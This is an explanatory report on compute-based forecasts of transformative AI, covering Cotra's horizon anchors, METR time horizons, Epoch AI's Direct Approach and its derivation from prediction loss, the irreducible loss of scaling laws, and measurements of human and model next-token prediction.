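They trace much of this to methods that estimate the value of an action from their own estimate for the next step, so errors add up over the horizon. In a simpler test, where an agent had to learn a sequence of 256 to 4,096 correct choices, a version that looked 64 steps ahead did better on long sequences than one that looked a single step ahead. Methods that shortened the horizon in this way also made better use of additional data on the robot tasks. The result doesn't carry over directly to language models, because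 next-token prediction doesn't have this problem, but it suggests that how much harder a long horizon makes learning depends on the algorithm as well as the task.

The "long" tasks in the language-model experiments are all short by Cotra's standards. A person could do five school maths problems in a few minutes. The models are also tiny compared with the largest ones. The results suggest that training needs may not grow in strict proportion to task length, and could grow either faster or slower. But they don't show how many examples a much larger model would need to learn a month-long job.

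### Effective horizon length and METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is easy to confuse with Cotra's effective horizon length. The effective horizon length describes the feedback during training, while the time horizon describes the tasks that a finished model can complete. A model trained only to predict the next token would have an effective horizon length of about one token, but it could still have a time horizon of an hour.

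The time horizon also varies with the type of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) estimates that the 50% time horizon is around 20 times longer on software engineering tasks with easily checked results than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of about four and now considers more than 100 plausible. One possible explanation is that automatic tests can give feedback within minutes on a project that would take a person weeks, so the project would have a short effective horizon in training.

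In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander argues that METR's measurements rule out Cotra's "seconds" anchor, because by February 2026 AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were approaching tasks that take a day. He also doubts that horizons of years are necessary, since most projects can be split into shorter parts. He suggests that many employees may stay at an AI company for less than a year and still do valuable work there.

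Cotra's short-horizon anchor is a claim about how much compute it would take to train a transformative system, not about which tasks the system must be able to do. On this anchor, a brain-sized network could become transformative by learning mostly from data points that last seconds or minutes. If models that learned mainly by predicting text can complete tasks that take hours, that supports the anchor, but only weakly, because developers also train these models with reinforcement learning on longer tasks and none of the models is transformative yet.

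It also seems that no one has tried as much compute as the anchor calls for. The essay says effective compute grows 10.7 times a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would have grown from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to about 10^29 in 2020 terms by 2026, which is still two orders of magnitude below Cotra's short-horizon median.

Alexander is right that a system limited to tasks of a few seconds would not be transformative, and this may be all he means. But his essay also supports a better argument against the anchor. He notes that time horizons started to rise faster around 2024, when developers began to use much more inference compute. If the faster rise depended on reinforcement learning over long chains of reasoning, then predicting text alone was not enough, and the average horizon in training has to be longer than a second. How much longer depends on the share of training compute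 used for long tasks.

### How Cotra changed her mind

In 2020, Cotra's model gave about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. By August 2022, Cotra personally put the chance at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. One of the main reasons for the earlier dates was that Cotra had become more confident in short horizons.

She had originally pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, including scientific research. By 2022, she thought it would be enough to automate most AI research. Suppose researchers need another ten years to build an AI scientist. If they first build AI systems that make AI research ten times faster, they will need only one year.

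She also expected AI research to be easier than most sciences to learn from short-horizon training. Code is extremely abundant and contains much of the reasoning that went into it, while a biology paper leaves out most of the thinking and experimentation behind its results.

This removed her main reason for expecting long horizons, which was that a model would need to learn as efficiently as people do. She still expected models to learn that efficiently eventually, but only after less efficient ones had greatly accelerated AI research.

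She therefore gave explicit weight to a new possibility, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of the brain. Its horizon would be about one second, compared with a median of 32 seconds for her original short-horizon anchor. The shorter horizon lowers the training compute requirement by 1.5 orders of magnitude. Developers could still add reinforcement learning, as long as it needed far less data than pretraining.

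She had not concluded that learning from long tasks took less compute than she had thought. Language models can pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt, but she didn't count this as evidence, because a person would spot the same pattern almost immediately. She would have been more impressed by a model that had trained on many video games and then learned to play an unfamiliar one decently within a few hours.

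Her revision depends on the claim that automating AI research would be enough to count as transformative, as she now holds. If computing power for experiments limits that research more than the supply of researchers does, automating the researchers' work would speed it up much less than tenfold.

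## How does the Direct Approach turn prediction loss into a human-level threshold?

Neither Cotra's original anchors nor her 2022 revision uses loss or any other measure of how well a language model predicts text. Loss is what scaling laws forecast, so it would be useful if some value of it marked human-level ability. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) propose a way to find such a value. Epoch AI calls their method the Direct Approach. They ask how much of a model's output a judge would have to read before recognising that no human wrote it. They argue that the model can do a job if the judge would have to read more text than the job involves.

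The Direct Approach defines a model's k-performance as the average number of samples a judge needs to tell the model reliably from a human expert. Its example is a chess program with a k-performance of 250 moves when the judge is a grandmaster. Almost all chess games end in fewer moves, so a grandmaster usually couldn't identify the program from a single game. The Direct Approach infers that the program plays about as well as a grandmaster, or better. For a language model, the samples are tokens.

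### From loss to evidence

Let p be the probability distribution of human text and q the distribution that the model has learned. The cross-entropy loss splits into two parts:

$$H(p,q) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q)$$

- H(p,q) is the model's loss on human text.
- H(p) is the entropy of human text.
- D(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(p/q) over human text. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

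Like Hoffmann and colleagues, Barnett and Besiroglu identify the irreducible loss E with the entropy, which leaves the reducible loss as the divergence. They use the originally published constants, since the corrected fit came a year later. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, these give:

$$\frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 0.247$$

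The unit is the nat per token, a nat being the unit of information when the logarithms are natural ones.

The divergence also determines how fast a judge can gather evidence. Imagine an ideal judge who knows both distributions and starts with even odds on whether a human or the model wrote a text. Suppose a human would write the next token 10% of the time in that position and the model would write it 8% of the time. The odds in favour of a human rise by a factor of 1.25, which adds 0.22 to their natural logarithm. Tokens that the model is more likely to write than a human lower the odds. If a human wrote the text, the log odds rise by an average of D(p‖q) per token, which is 0.247 for Chinchilla.

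The judge stops on reaching 90% confidence, when the odds are 9 to 1 one way or the other and their logarithm is 2.20 or −2.20. Nine verdicts in ten will be right, so the average evidence for the truth at the end is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or 1.76. A theorem from the statistics of sequential tests, Wald's identity, equates this total with the average number of tokens multiplied by the average evidence per token. Therefore:

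$$k_{\text{ideal}} \approx \frac{1.76}{D} = \frac{1.76}{0.247} \approx 7 \text{ tokens}$$

Seven tokens is five or six words. No person could identify a model from so little, but no person knows the exact probability of every word in every context either. (The figure is rough, because a single surprising token can carry the odds far past 9 to 1.)

Wald's identity in this form requires independent samples, but each word of a text depends on the words before it. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore treat language as a stationary ergodic process, meaning that the statistics of the text are the same throughout and that one long enough sample will show all of them. The evidence per token then approaches D as the text gets longer. They acknowledge that real language doesn't strictly satisfy either condition.

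### From an ideal judge to a human one

To allow for human limitations, Barnett and Besiroglu introduce a slowdown factor S, the number of times more text a human judge needs than the ideal one:

$$k_{\text{human}} \approx \frac{1.76\,S}{D}$$

K-performance rises with the slowdown, because a slower judge needs more text to tell the model's output from human writing. The Direct Approach states that k-performance scales with the inverse of the slowdown, but this must be a slip, since its own chart shows k-performance rising. Chinchilla's output would pass as human for about 70 tokens with a slowdown of 10, roughly the length of a tweet, and for about 360 tokens with a slowdown of 50, the length of a short blog post.

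In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, the blog post that introduced the method, Barnett also uses the chart to infer the slowdown from how long Chinchilla could reason coherently. Someone who thinks it could do so for the length of a tweet, but not for a short blog post, should put the slowdown between 10 and 50. Barnett then follows the lines for those two values up to the length of a scientific manuscript. This convinced him that a transformative model would probably need between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, with about 10^40 as a reasonable hard upper bound.

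### What a longer text costs

Suppose a model counts as transformative once a human judge with a slowdown of 50 needs 20,000 tokens to identify it. An ideal judge would need 400 tokens, so the model's reducible loss has to fall to 1.76/400, or 0.0044 nats, which is about 1/56 of Chinchilla's.

When a developer divides the compute C optimally between network size and data, the original constants give:

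$$D(C) \approx 814 \left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{-0.154}$$

Setting this equal to 0.0044 gives about 1.2 × 10^35 FLOP, or roughly 200 billion times Chinchilla's training compute. The network would have about 4 × 10^15 parameters and train on about 5 × 10^18 tokens, which is roughly 600 million for every person alive. Using the formula this way assumes that much text exists.

The result is extremely sensitive to the length required, because D falls so slowly as compute grows. Since k-performance is inversely proportional to D, the compute requirement follows this rule:

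$$C \propto \left(\frac{k}{S}\right)^{1/0.154} \approx \left(\frac{k}{S}\right)^{6.5}$$

Requiring ten times as many tokens therefore costs 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute, and merely doubling the number multiplies the cost by about 90. An error in the slowdown has the same effect in the opposite direction. Barnett and Besiroglu describe the relationship between compute and k-performance as linear, which is true only on their chart's logarithmic axes. Ten times the compute buys only about 42% more tokens. (The corrected fit would lower the 6.5 to about 5.6.)

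The values of k and S come from members of Epoch AI's own staff, whose guesses Barnett and Besiroglu averaged. For the slowdown, the 15th percentile is 9.85 and the 85th is 289. For the number of tokens, the same percentiles are 3,129 and 141,714. Both distributions are lognormal, so their medians are about 53 and 21,000. Putting these values into the formula gives the following training requirements in FLOP:

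| Tokens a human judge must need | Slowdown 9.85 | Slowdown 53 | Slowdown 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,129 | 10^34 | 10^30 | 10^25 |
| 21,000 | 10^40 | 10^35 | 10^30 |
| 141,714 | 10^45 | 10^40 | 10^36 |

If the two inputs are independent, the requirement has a standard deviation of about seven orders of magnitude, so the middle 95% of the distribution covers about 27 orders, even without uncertainty in the scaling law. Barnett criticises Cotra's distribution as relatively uninformative because it spans more than 20 orders. The Direct Approach has fewer inputs than the biological anchors model, but it raises the ratio of its two main guesses to the power of 6.5.

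Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a later version, explains where the token range came from. The staff anchored their guesses to the length of a typical scientific paper, which Epoch AI puts at 5,600 tokens. The median of 21,000 is thus nearly four papers. Asking for only one would reduce the requirement by 3.7 orders of magnitude, from about 10^35 FLOP to about 10^31. (The page also prints 306 instead of 406.4 for A. If the model really used that value, it would lower the requirement by a factor of a little over two.)

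### Is indistinguishable text proof of competence?

Barnett and Besiroglu's central assumption is that "indistinguishability implies competence". If a model's work were worse than an expert's in some way, a judge could use the defect to tell the two apart, so work that no judge can distinguish from an expert's must be at least as good.

This is convincing when the judge can read without limit and notice everything. It's weaker when the judge only has to reach 90% confidence within a fixed length. Suppose that 5% of scientists' papers and 40% of the model's contain a fatal error, and that the papers are otherwise alike. A judge who reads one paper and finds a fatal error has odds of 8 to 1 that the model wrote it, or 89% confidence, which is just short of the threshold. The model therefore passes a one-paper test even though it makes fatal errors eight times as often as scientists do. This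 is a reason to require several papers, as Epoch AI's median in effect does.

The text also has to contain evidence of the ability being measured. Barnett simplifies scientific research to writing high-quality papers. He reasons that a process that reliably produces good papers must also be carrying out the other steps of research. A commenter on his post objected that most science requires looking at the world, which is why people spend heavily on scientific equipment. A model could describe a plausible experiment that nobody performed, and a reader might be unable to tell. Barnett agreed, and said he was trying to predict when models would reason reliably over long sequences. He too found it questionable to assume that transformative AI would follow.

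Another commenter doubted that the length of the finished text measures the difficulty of the work. A law of nature may fit in a one-line equation, but finding it requires keeping far more in mind. This suggests that the method should assume a text longer than a scientific paper, and each tenfold increase in length adds 6.5 orders of magnitude to the estimate of training compute.

Others pointed out that important papers go beyond everything already written, so a model could match the existing literature by recombining known ideas and still be unable to write such a paper. Barnett replied that models such as GPT-3.5 already produced novel work, and cited GPT-3.5's poetry. But a new poem can succeed by following familiar forms, so the poetry doesn't establish that a model can produce the new ideas an important paper needs.

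Conversely, a model can be competent without being indistinguishable from a human. Barnett and Besiroglu give the example of a Go program that plays extremely well but unlike any person. Style can also reveal that a language model wrote a text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found that these users accurately detect AI-generated text and rely heavily on words that AI systems favour. Such words make a report easy to identify as AI-generated, but they don't make its analysis worse.

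The Direct Approach would therefore give only an upper bound on the compute requirement, even if everything else in it were right. Barnett warned that the bound may be too far above the true requirement to be useful, and he thought the whole framework would most likely prove useless for forecasting. A commenter on *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* similarly argued that imitating people is an inefficient way to train a powerful system, so developers would switch to something better. The commenter found a requirement near 10^29 FLOP more reasonable than one near 10^35. Barnett replied that his personal estimate was already several orders of magnitude below the model's output.

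Epoch AI's interactive model makes a similar correction by shrinking each requirement's distance from 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, to five-sevenths of its original size. A requirement of 10^35 FLOP becomes about 10^32, close to Barnett's own central estimate. Epoch AI does this because it considers the bound unlikely to be more than a few orders of magnitude too high as long as models of the present type remain dominant. This is a judgement about future training methods, which the scaling law does not cover.

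### The divergence runs in the wrong direction

Training loss measures D(p‖q), an average over human text that determines how quickly an ideal judge recognises human text as human. But k-performance concerns a judge reading the model's text, where the average evidence per token is D(q‖p). Barnett and Besiroglu give a formula for each case, but the scaling law provides only D(p‖q).

If the model differs from people through many tiny errors in its probabilities across all tokens, the two divergences are almost equal, so the substitution is harmless. But the divergences can be very different if the model makes rare, glaring mistakes.

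A model could write exactly like a person, except for a 0.44% chance at each token of producing something no person would ever write. This lowers the probability it gives to each token people do write by 0.44%, so its reducible loss is −ln(1 − 0.0044), or about 0.0044 nats, which is the threshold from the worked example. A human judge would need 20,000 tokens to identify this model according to the formula, but it makes a glaring mistake about once every 230 tokens, so an ordinary reader would catch it within a page.

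The forecaster Nuño Sempere identified part of this problem in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023), which Epoch AI hosts. He notes that the derivation assumes a judge's confidence will be close to the threshold when the judge stops. This assumption fails when a model's output is perfect except for an occasional clear giveaway, such as a malformed hand in a picture or an unnatural chess move. Sempere expected the assumption to introduce little error overall, but it introduces a lot in the example above because a single mistake is enough for the judge to decide.

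Some of the bound does survive. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the accuracy of any judge who reads n tokens and starts with even odds is at most:

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{nD}{2}}$$

This limit applies whether a human or the model wrote the text, and D can be the divergence that training loss measures. Nobody can reach 90% accuracy until the text is at least 1.28/D tokens long. With the worked example's reducible loss of 0.0044, that is about 290 tokens, so nobody can reliably identify the model from a couple of paragraphs.

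The increase from 290 tokens to 20,000 depends only on the slowdown factor. People notice glaring mistakes almost as quickly as an ideal judge would, so the slowdown is close to one for a model that makes them. To guarantee 20,000 tokens whatever kind of mistake the model makes, the reducible loss would have to fall to 0.000064, which takes about 10^47 FLOP. The figure of 10^35 FLOP is therefore an upper bound only if people are about 50 times slower than an ideal judge at noticing the model's remaining mistakes.

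There is some evidence that models write less like people than their loss suggests. In training, a model continues from human text, but when it generates text it continues from its own earlier output, including any mistakes. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that text generated by GPT-2 and an older type of network became less predictable the longer it ran.

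*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports the same pattern in newer models, averaging over 5,000 generated samples per model. As texts got longer, the loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly, while the entropy of the models' own text kept rising. A judge would therefore probably gather evidence faster late in a text than at the start, and the formula would overstate k-performance at long lengths.

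*Entropy Calibration* and the 2019 work measured models with far more reducible loss than 0.0044, so the drift might be negligible at the threshold, but no theorem guarantees this. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) proves that in the worst case even a small cross-entropy does little to constrain what a model generates.

### What an average can hide

Loss is also an average over all the text in the training data. If 1% of that text is scientific and the model predicts the other 99% perfectly, an average reducible loss of 0.0044 nats per token would mean a reducible loss of 0.44 on the scientific text, which is worse than Chinchilla's average over all text.

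A real model wouldn't divide its errors so unevenly, but a commenter on Barnett's post described a milder form of the same problem. AI companies have probably already trained on all the scientific papers they can find. If they now add mostly unrelated text, the overall loss could keep falling while scientific ability stays the same. Barnett told another commenter that he would like to include a scaling law for scientific tasks in his model but had no data for one.

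Treating language as stationary and ergodic may also be a problem because what people write depends on events that never appear in the text, such as the result of an experiment or a conversation the day before. One commenter argued that a model trained only on the text will tend to make up such causes, and that ignoring this probably makes the forecast dates too early. Sempere wondered whether texts containing new scientific discoveries could be ergodic, though he thought the assumption was a respectable simplification.

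The threshold also requires E to be very close to the true entropy of human text. Another commenter objected that E is only the loss that one type of network approaches on one collection of data. Barnett accepted that real networks might never reach the entropy of English, partly because they can see only a limited amount of preceding text. If a network's loss could never get within 0.0044 nats of that entropy, no amount of compute would reach the threshold in the worked example.

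### Can anyone measure the slowdown?

Barnett and Besiroglu describe a human judge in two ways. In the first, the judge notices all the evidence but updates too little, dividing the logarithm of each piece of evidence by S. In the second, the judge notices only a fraction 1/S of the evidence but draws the right conclusion from it. They treat the two descriptions as equivalent because the average update per token is the same.

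The two judges differ in how often they are right. If the under-updating judge has a slowdown of 50 and claims 90% confidence, the evidence already supports odds of 9^50 to 1, so this judge would almost never be wrong. Sempere objects that people would notice they were almost always right and start deciding sooner, which would shrink the slowdown. His objection doesn't apply to the inattentive judge, who can't correct for clues they never saw.

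Sempere thinks people also get the direction of evidence wrong, taking evidence for a human author as evidence for a machine. Judges who do this might reach 90% confidence quickly and often be wrong. More text wouldn't necessarily help them, so no single slowdown factor would describe them.

Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment to measure the slowdown. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. The researchers would let them practise and reward them for speed and for being right about 90% of the time. The slowdown is the average number of tokens the volunteers needed divided by the number an ideal judge would need. Repeating the experiment with different models would show whether the slowdown is constant.

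Nobody appears to have published results from such an experiment. Epoch AI's interactive model, last updated in March 2024, still relies on the staff poll, and Epoch describes the slowdown as perhaps the most subjective of the model's inputs. Russell and colleagues' work on frequent ChatGPT users suggests that the slowdown depends on who is judging and could fall as people become familiar with AI-generated text. Their work doesn't measure the slowdown, because that would require comparing people with an ideal judge.

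The ideal judge's performance would also be hard to calculate. Researchers can estimate D(p‖q) by subtracting E from a model's loss on human text. To calculate D(q‖p), they would need to know how likely a person was to write each sentence the model produced, which they can't measure directly.

Barnett and Besiroglu also suggest testing the method on tic-tac-toe, chess and Go by comparing its predicted compute for human-level play with the amount that programs needed. This would help show how large k has to be for a given task. It would be less useful for estimating the slowdown for prose, which may change as models improve. The slowdown will rise if obvious mistakes disappear first, because the remaining differences will be harder for people to see, and it will fall if practised readers learn what to look for. If the slowdown fell from 50 to 5 between today's models and the threshold, the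 requirement would rise from about 10^35 FLOP to between 10^41 and 10^42.

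## How much of a language model's loss is irreducible, and what loss do humans reach?

The Direct Approach treats the irreducible loss E as the entropy of human text. Other forecasters have treated matching a person's loss at predicting text as a sign of human-level ability. These three quantities differ because the entropy depends only on the text, E also depends on the type of network and on how well the formula fits, and a person's loss depends on how well that person guesses. Available measurements suggest that people's loss is far higher than the other two.

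### Measuring the entropy of English

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated the entropy of English in 1951 with a guessing game. A subject saw the beginning of a passage and guessed the next letter until they got it right, then moved on to the letter after it. Shannon recorded how many guesses each letter took. An identical twin who made the same guesses could rebuild the passage from these numbers, so they contain all the information in the text. Most of the numbers are ones, so their entropy is low and easy to estimate. As Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, report it, Shannon's estimate for long passages was between 0.6 and 1.0 bits per letter. (A bit is the unit of information when logarithms are taken to base 2.)

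Guesses reveal which letters a subject considers likeliest but not how confident they are. Thomas Cover and Roger King (1978), in *A convergent gambling estimate of the entropy of English*, therefore asked their subjects to bet. There were 27 symbols, the letters and a space, and the odds were 27 for 1. A subject who puts a fraction b of their money on the right symbol ends up with 27b times as much as before. If they start with one dollar and have S dollars after n letters, the estimate is:

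$$\log_2 27 - \frac{1}{n}\log_2 S = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 b_i$$

The right-hand side is the cross-entropy loss of a predictor whose probabilities are the subject's bets. Cover and King's result was about 1.3 bits per letter, which means a subject's money grew about elevenfold with each letter. This figure is a direct measurement of how well people predict text. It is also an upper bound on the entropy, because someone who doesn't know the true probabilities bets less well than someone who does.

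To compare these figures with a language model's loss, we need to convert bits per character into nats per token. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) converts nats per token into bits per character by dividing by the number of characters per token and by the natural logarithm of 2, so we multiply by both. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, found an average of 4.79 characters per token for OLMo 2, a small open model, on a large collection of web pages. At that rate, one bit per character is 3.32 nats per token.

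| Quantity | Bits per character | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Cover and King's bettors | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Shannon's estimate of the entropy | 0.6 to 1.0 | 2.0 to 3.3 |
| Chinchilla's loss, from the refitted formula | 0.59 | 1.97 |
| E in the refit | 0.55 | 1.82 |
| E as Hoffmann and colleagues published it | 0.51 | 1.69 |

The comparison is rough, partly because Shannon's subjects didn't have to predict capitals, digits or punctuation. DeepMind's models also had a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, compared with 100,000 for OLMo 2, so their tokens were probably shorter. If those tokens averaged four characters, the last three figures in bits per character would be a fifth higher, and Chinchilla's loss would be 0.71.

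Either way, Chinchilla's loss is near the bottom of Shannon's range. A predictor's average loss can't be lower than the entropy of the text, so the entropy of the text Chinchilla trained on is probably below most of that range.

### Does the entropy level off?

Shannon thought that seeing more than about 100 preceding letters would hardly improve a prediction. In 1990, Wolfgang Hilberg argued that Shannon's data also fitted a curve in which the entropy per letter keeps falling, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of preceding letters. If that continued forever, the entropy per letter would approach zero.

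Language models make it possible to test this on much longer passages. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek gave four models about 30,000 strings of web text and measured how next-token loss depended on the amount of preceding text. The loss was within Shannon's bounds at 100 characters, but continued to fall slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the longest context they tested. If words in a text depended directly on one another only up to some maximum distance, the loss would stop falling beyond that distance.

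The result depends on the kind of text. Poems had a higher loss and seemed to reach a plateau. Scheibner and colleagues don't know whether this is due to poetry itself or to the amount of poetry in the models' training data.

Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy extended the test to documents of 131,008 tokens, using 500 historical books and 500 long scientific documents. Each doubling of the context still lowered the loss, but by less each time. For the larger of their two Llama models on books, each doubling reduced the loss by about 78% as much as the one before. If this pattern continued forever, all the remaining doublings together would lower the loss by about four and a half times as much as the next one alone. That total is finite, so the entropy could still be well above zero, and Lufkin and colleagues treat its value as unknown.

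This is a problem for a method that depends on how close a model's loss is to the entropy. In the Direct Approach's worked example, the reducible loss has to fall to 0.0044 nats per token, or about 0.0013 bits per character. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* puts the noise in published measurements of loss at long contexts at about ±0.02 bits per character, about 15 times as much. Measurements this noisy could not show that a model had reached the threshold.

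### What E depends on

E is measured per token, so it depends on the tokenizer. If a text has 0.55 bits of entropy per character, a perfect predictor would have a loss of 1.52 nats per token with tokens that average 4 characters, and 1.83 with tokens that average 4.79. This difference comes only from the tokenizer, and it is more than twice the difference between the original E and the refit.

E also depends on the choice of text. Lufkin and colleagues found a lower loss on scientific documents than on books, so a developer who trains on more science could get a lower E without building a better kind of network. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that the published scaling law applies only to the models and data DeepMind used to derive it.

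E is also higher because a network can see only a limited amount of preceding text. Barnett conceded that this limit might keep real networks from reaching the entropy. The formula includes this extra loss in its irreducible term, although a network with a longer context could remove some of it.

Some evidence suggests that models learn to use distant text late in training. Scheibner and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and tested it at intervals. Its loss quickly approached its final value when it had little preceding text, but fell much more slowly when it had long contexts. A fit to small or briefly trained models might therefore provide little information about how a very large model would learn to use an entire paper.

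### Why the value of E is uncertain

Nobody has trained a model whose loss is close to E. Under the refitted formula, Chinchilla had 0.157 nats of reducible loss, and most of the models used for the fit had considerably more. E is an extrapolation from how the curve bends at higher losses.

Small mistakes in the fitting can substantially change the estimate of irreducible loss, E. DeepMind's fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. The published E was 0.12 lower than the estimate from the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, which has a standard error of 0.03.

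Their own estimate is also uncertain. They had to read the losses from the colours of points in a published chart, a method accurate to about 0.01. They also left out five runs in which large networks trained on very little text and had unusually high losses. Including those runs raises E to 1.89. Both uncertainties are larger than 0.0044, the reducible loss in the worked example.

### How E affects the compute requirement

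The Direct Approach's formula for the compute requirement uses only the reducible loss, so it doesn't include the irreducible loss, E. But E and the exponents are fitted together, so a different E usually comes with different exponents.

Suppose the loss falls from 2.6 to 2.2 when compute grows a hundredfold. If the irreducible loss, E, is 1.8, the reducible loss has halved, from 0.8 to 0.4. If E is 2.0, it has fallen by two-thirds, from 0.6 to 0.2. If every further hundredfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by the same fraction, getting it down to 0.004 would take another 13 orders of magnitude of compute if E is 1.8, but only seven if E is 2.0. The higher value of E requires less compute because there is less reducible loss left and each increase in compute removes a larger fraction of it.

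The same thing happens with the Chinchilla data. When a developer divides compute optimally between network size and text, the number of orders of magnitude that it costs to require ten times as many tokens is:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} + \frac{1}{\beta}$$

The table gives this value for each fit, and the compute needed for the worked example of 20,000 tokens and a slowdown of 50.

| Fit | E | α | β | Cost of ten times the tokens, in orders of magnitude | Requirement in FLOP |
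|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.69 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 6.5 | 1.2 × 10^35 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 5.6 | 3 × 10^32 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, with the five outliers | 1.89 | 0.345 | 0.452 | 5.1 | 1.4 × 10^31 |

Correcting the fit lowers the requirement by 2.6 orders of magnitude. If computing power grows fivefold a year, that brings the forecast date forward by almost four years. Including the five outliers would bring it forward by almost two more years. The fit with the outliers is much less certain, because the standard error on B, the constant that multiplies the data term, is about five times B.

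The correction lowers the compute requirement by less if a forecaster infers the slowdown from Chinchilla's own output, as Barnett did. With the original constants, a slowdown of 50 meant that Chinchilla could pass as human for about 360 tokens. The refit puts Chinchilla closer to human text, so an ideal judge would need 11 tokens to identify it instead of seven. If people still need 360, their slowdown must be about 32. The requirement is then about 4 × 10^33 FLOP, so the correction lowers it by 1.5 orders of magnitude instead of 2.6. This is the only step where E directly affects the result, because it determines how much of Chinchilla's loss counts as reducible.

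### More recent fits

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* reports that three plausible ways of counting the parameters in DeepMind's models lead to about the same constants. The researchers then deliberately raised or lowered every model's count by up to 40 million parameters. (The smallest model had 42 million.) Going from the largest subtraction to the largest addition raised E from 1.565 to 1.897 and α from 0.199 to 0.481, while β showed no clear trend. If β stays at 0.366, requiring ten times as many tokens increases the training compute needed by 7.8 orders of magnitude at the lowest α and 4.8 at the highest.

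Nobody is likely to miscount a small model by that much, but researchers disagree about whether to include embedding parameters, the numbers that a network stores for each token in its vocabulary. The paper cites earlier work in which including them raised the exponent for network size from 0.135 to 0.366.

Some uncertainty would remain even with better counting. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the usual formula to four published sets of training runs, including DeepMind's and the ones Meta used to plan its Llama 3 models. They then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well. When they extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set, in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

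Part of this spread comes from poor fitting, since the standard procedure's error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But in an artificial example with ten data points, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves that differed by a factor of 75, even though both had errors within 1% of the best fit's.

An extrapolation of 300 times is short for these forecasts. The largest run in the DeepMind data used for the refit took 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and the refitted requirement in the worked example is 100 billion times that. The uncertainty is one or two orders of magnitude at 300 times the largest run and will probably be much greater at 100 billion times, so the requirement in the table could be wrong by far more than the difference between the table's rows.

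### Human prediction as a target

Before the Direct Approach, some people proposed simply extrapolating the loss until it reached the human level. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen compared language models' loss with an estimated human loss of about 0.7 bits per character. He argued that the gap contained everything the models still failed to understand, including common sense and reasoning about causes, so a model that closed it would have had to learn these things. Barnett made a similar forecast in 2021 by extrapolating language models' performance to estimates of the human level, though he later decided that he had skipped important details.

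The estimate of human performance was the weak point. A widely cited 2020 presentation put human perplexity at 12 per word, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A perplexity of 12 means a predictor is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely words.

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced the figure of 12 for human perplexity to a study in which people rated how human various sentences sounded, rather than predicting words. The study's researchers fitted a curve relating the ratings of several weak language models to their perplexity, then extended it far beyond those models to the rating that human sentences received.

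To replace this estimate, the researchers ran two experiments with text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In the first, 60 people guessed the next token of a passage, saw the right answer, and then guessed the one after it. The participants were staff and advisers of the researchers' laboratory or members of a Facebook group, and earned $30 an hour. Together they made 18,530 guesses, and 29% were right.

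GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same collection. Even GPT-Neo-125M, an open model about 1,400 times smaller than GPT-3, did better than every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

Some of this gap may come from the players' unfamiliarity with how models divide text into tokens. The gap shrank considerably when the researchers counted only tokens that were complete words. They couldn't tell whether this was because the filter removed word fragments or because it also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do.

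Their result agrees with other work. Shlegeris and colleagues cite a 2022 study of a podcast transcript in which the combined guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time and GPT-2's guesses 36%.

### Estimating a person's loss

Accuracy counts only the top guess, while loss depends on the probability given to the right token. It isn't practical for people to write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so in the second experiment 54 participants compared two tokens at a time. In each round, a participant saw up to 120 tokens of text and two possible next tokens, the real one and one from the smallest version of GPT-2. The participant then rated how likely a given one of the two was to be real, choosing from 11 probabilities ranging from 1% to 99%.

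These comparisons determine a person's probability for the right token, because the probabilities must add up to one. Suppose there were only three possible tokens, and someone thought the two wrong ones were half as likely and a quarter as likely as the right one. Their probability for the right one would be 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or about 57%. With a full vocabulary, the researchers used a small sample of wrong tokens and gave more weight to those that GPT-2 rarely produces, since each of these represents many others outside the sample.

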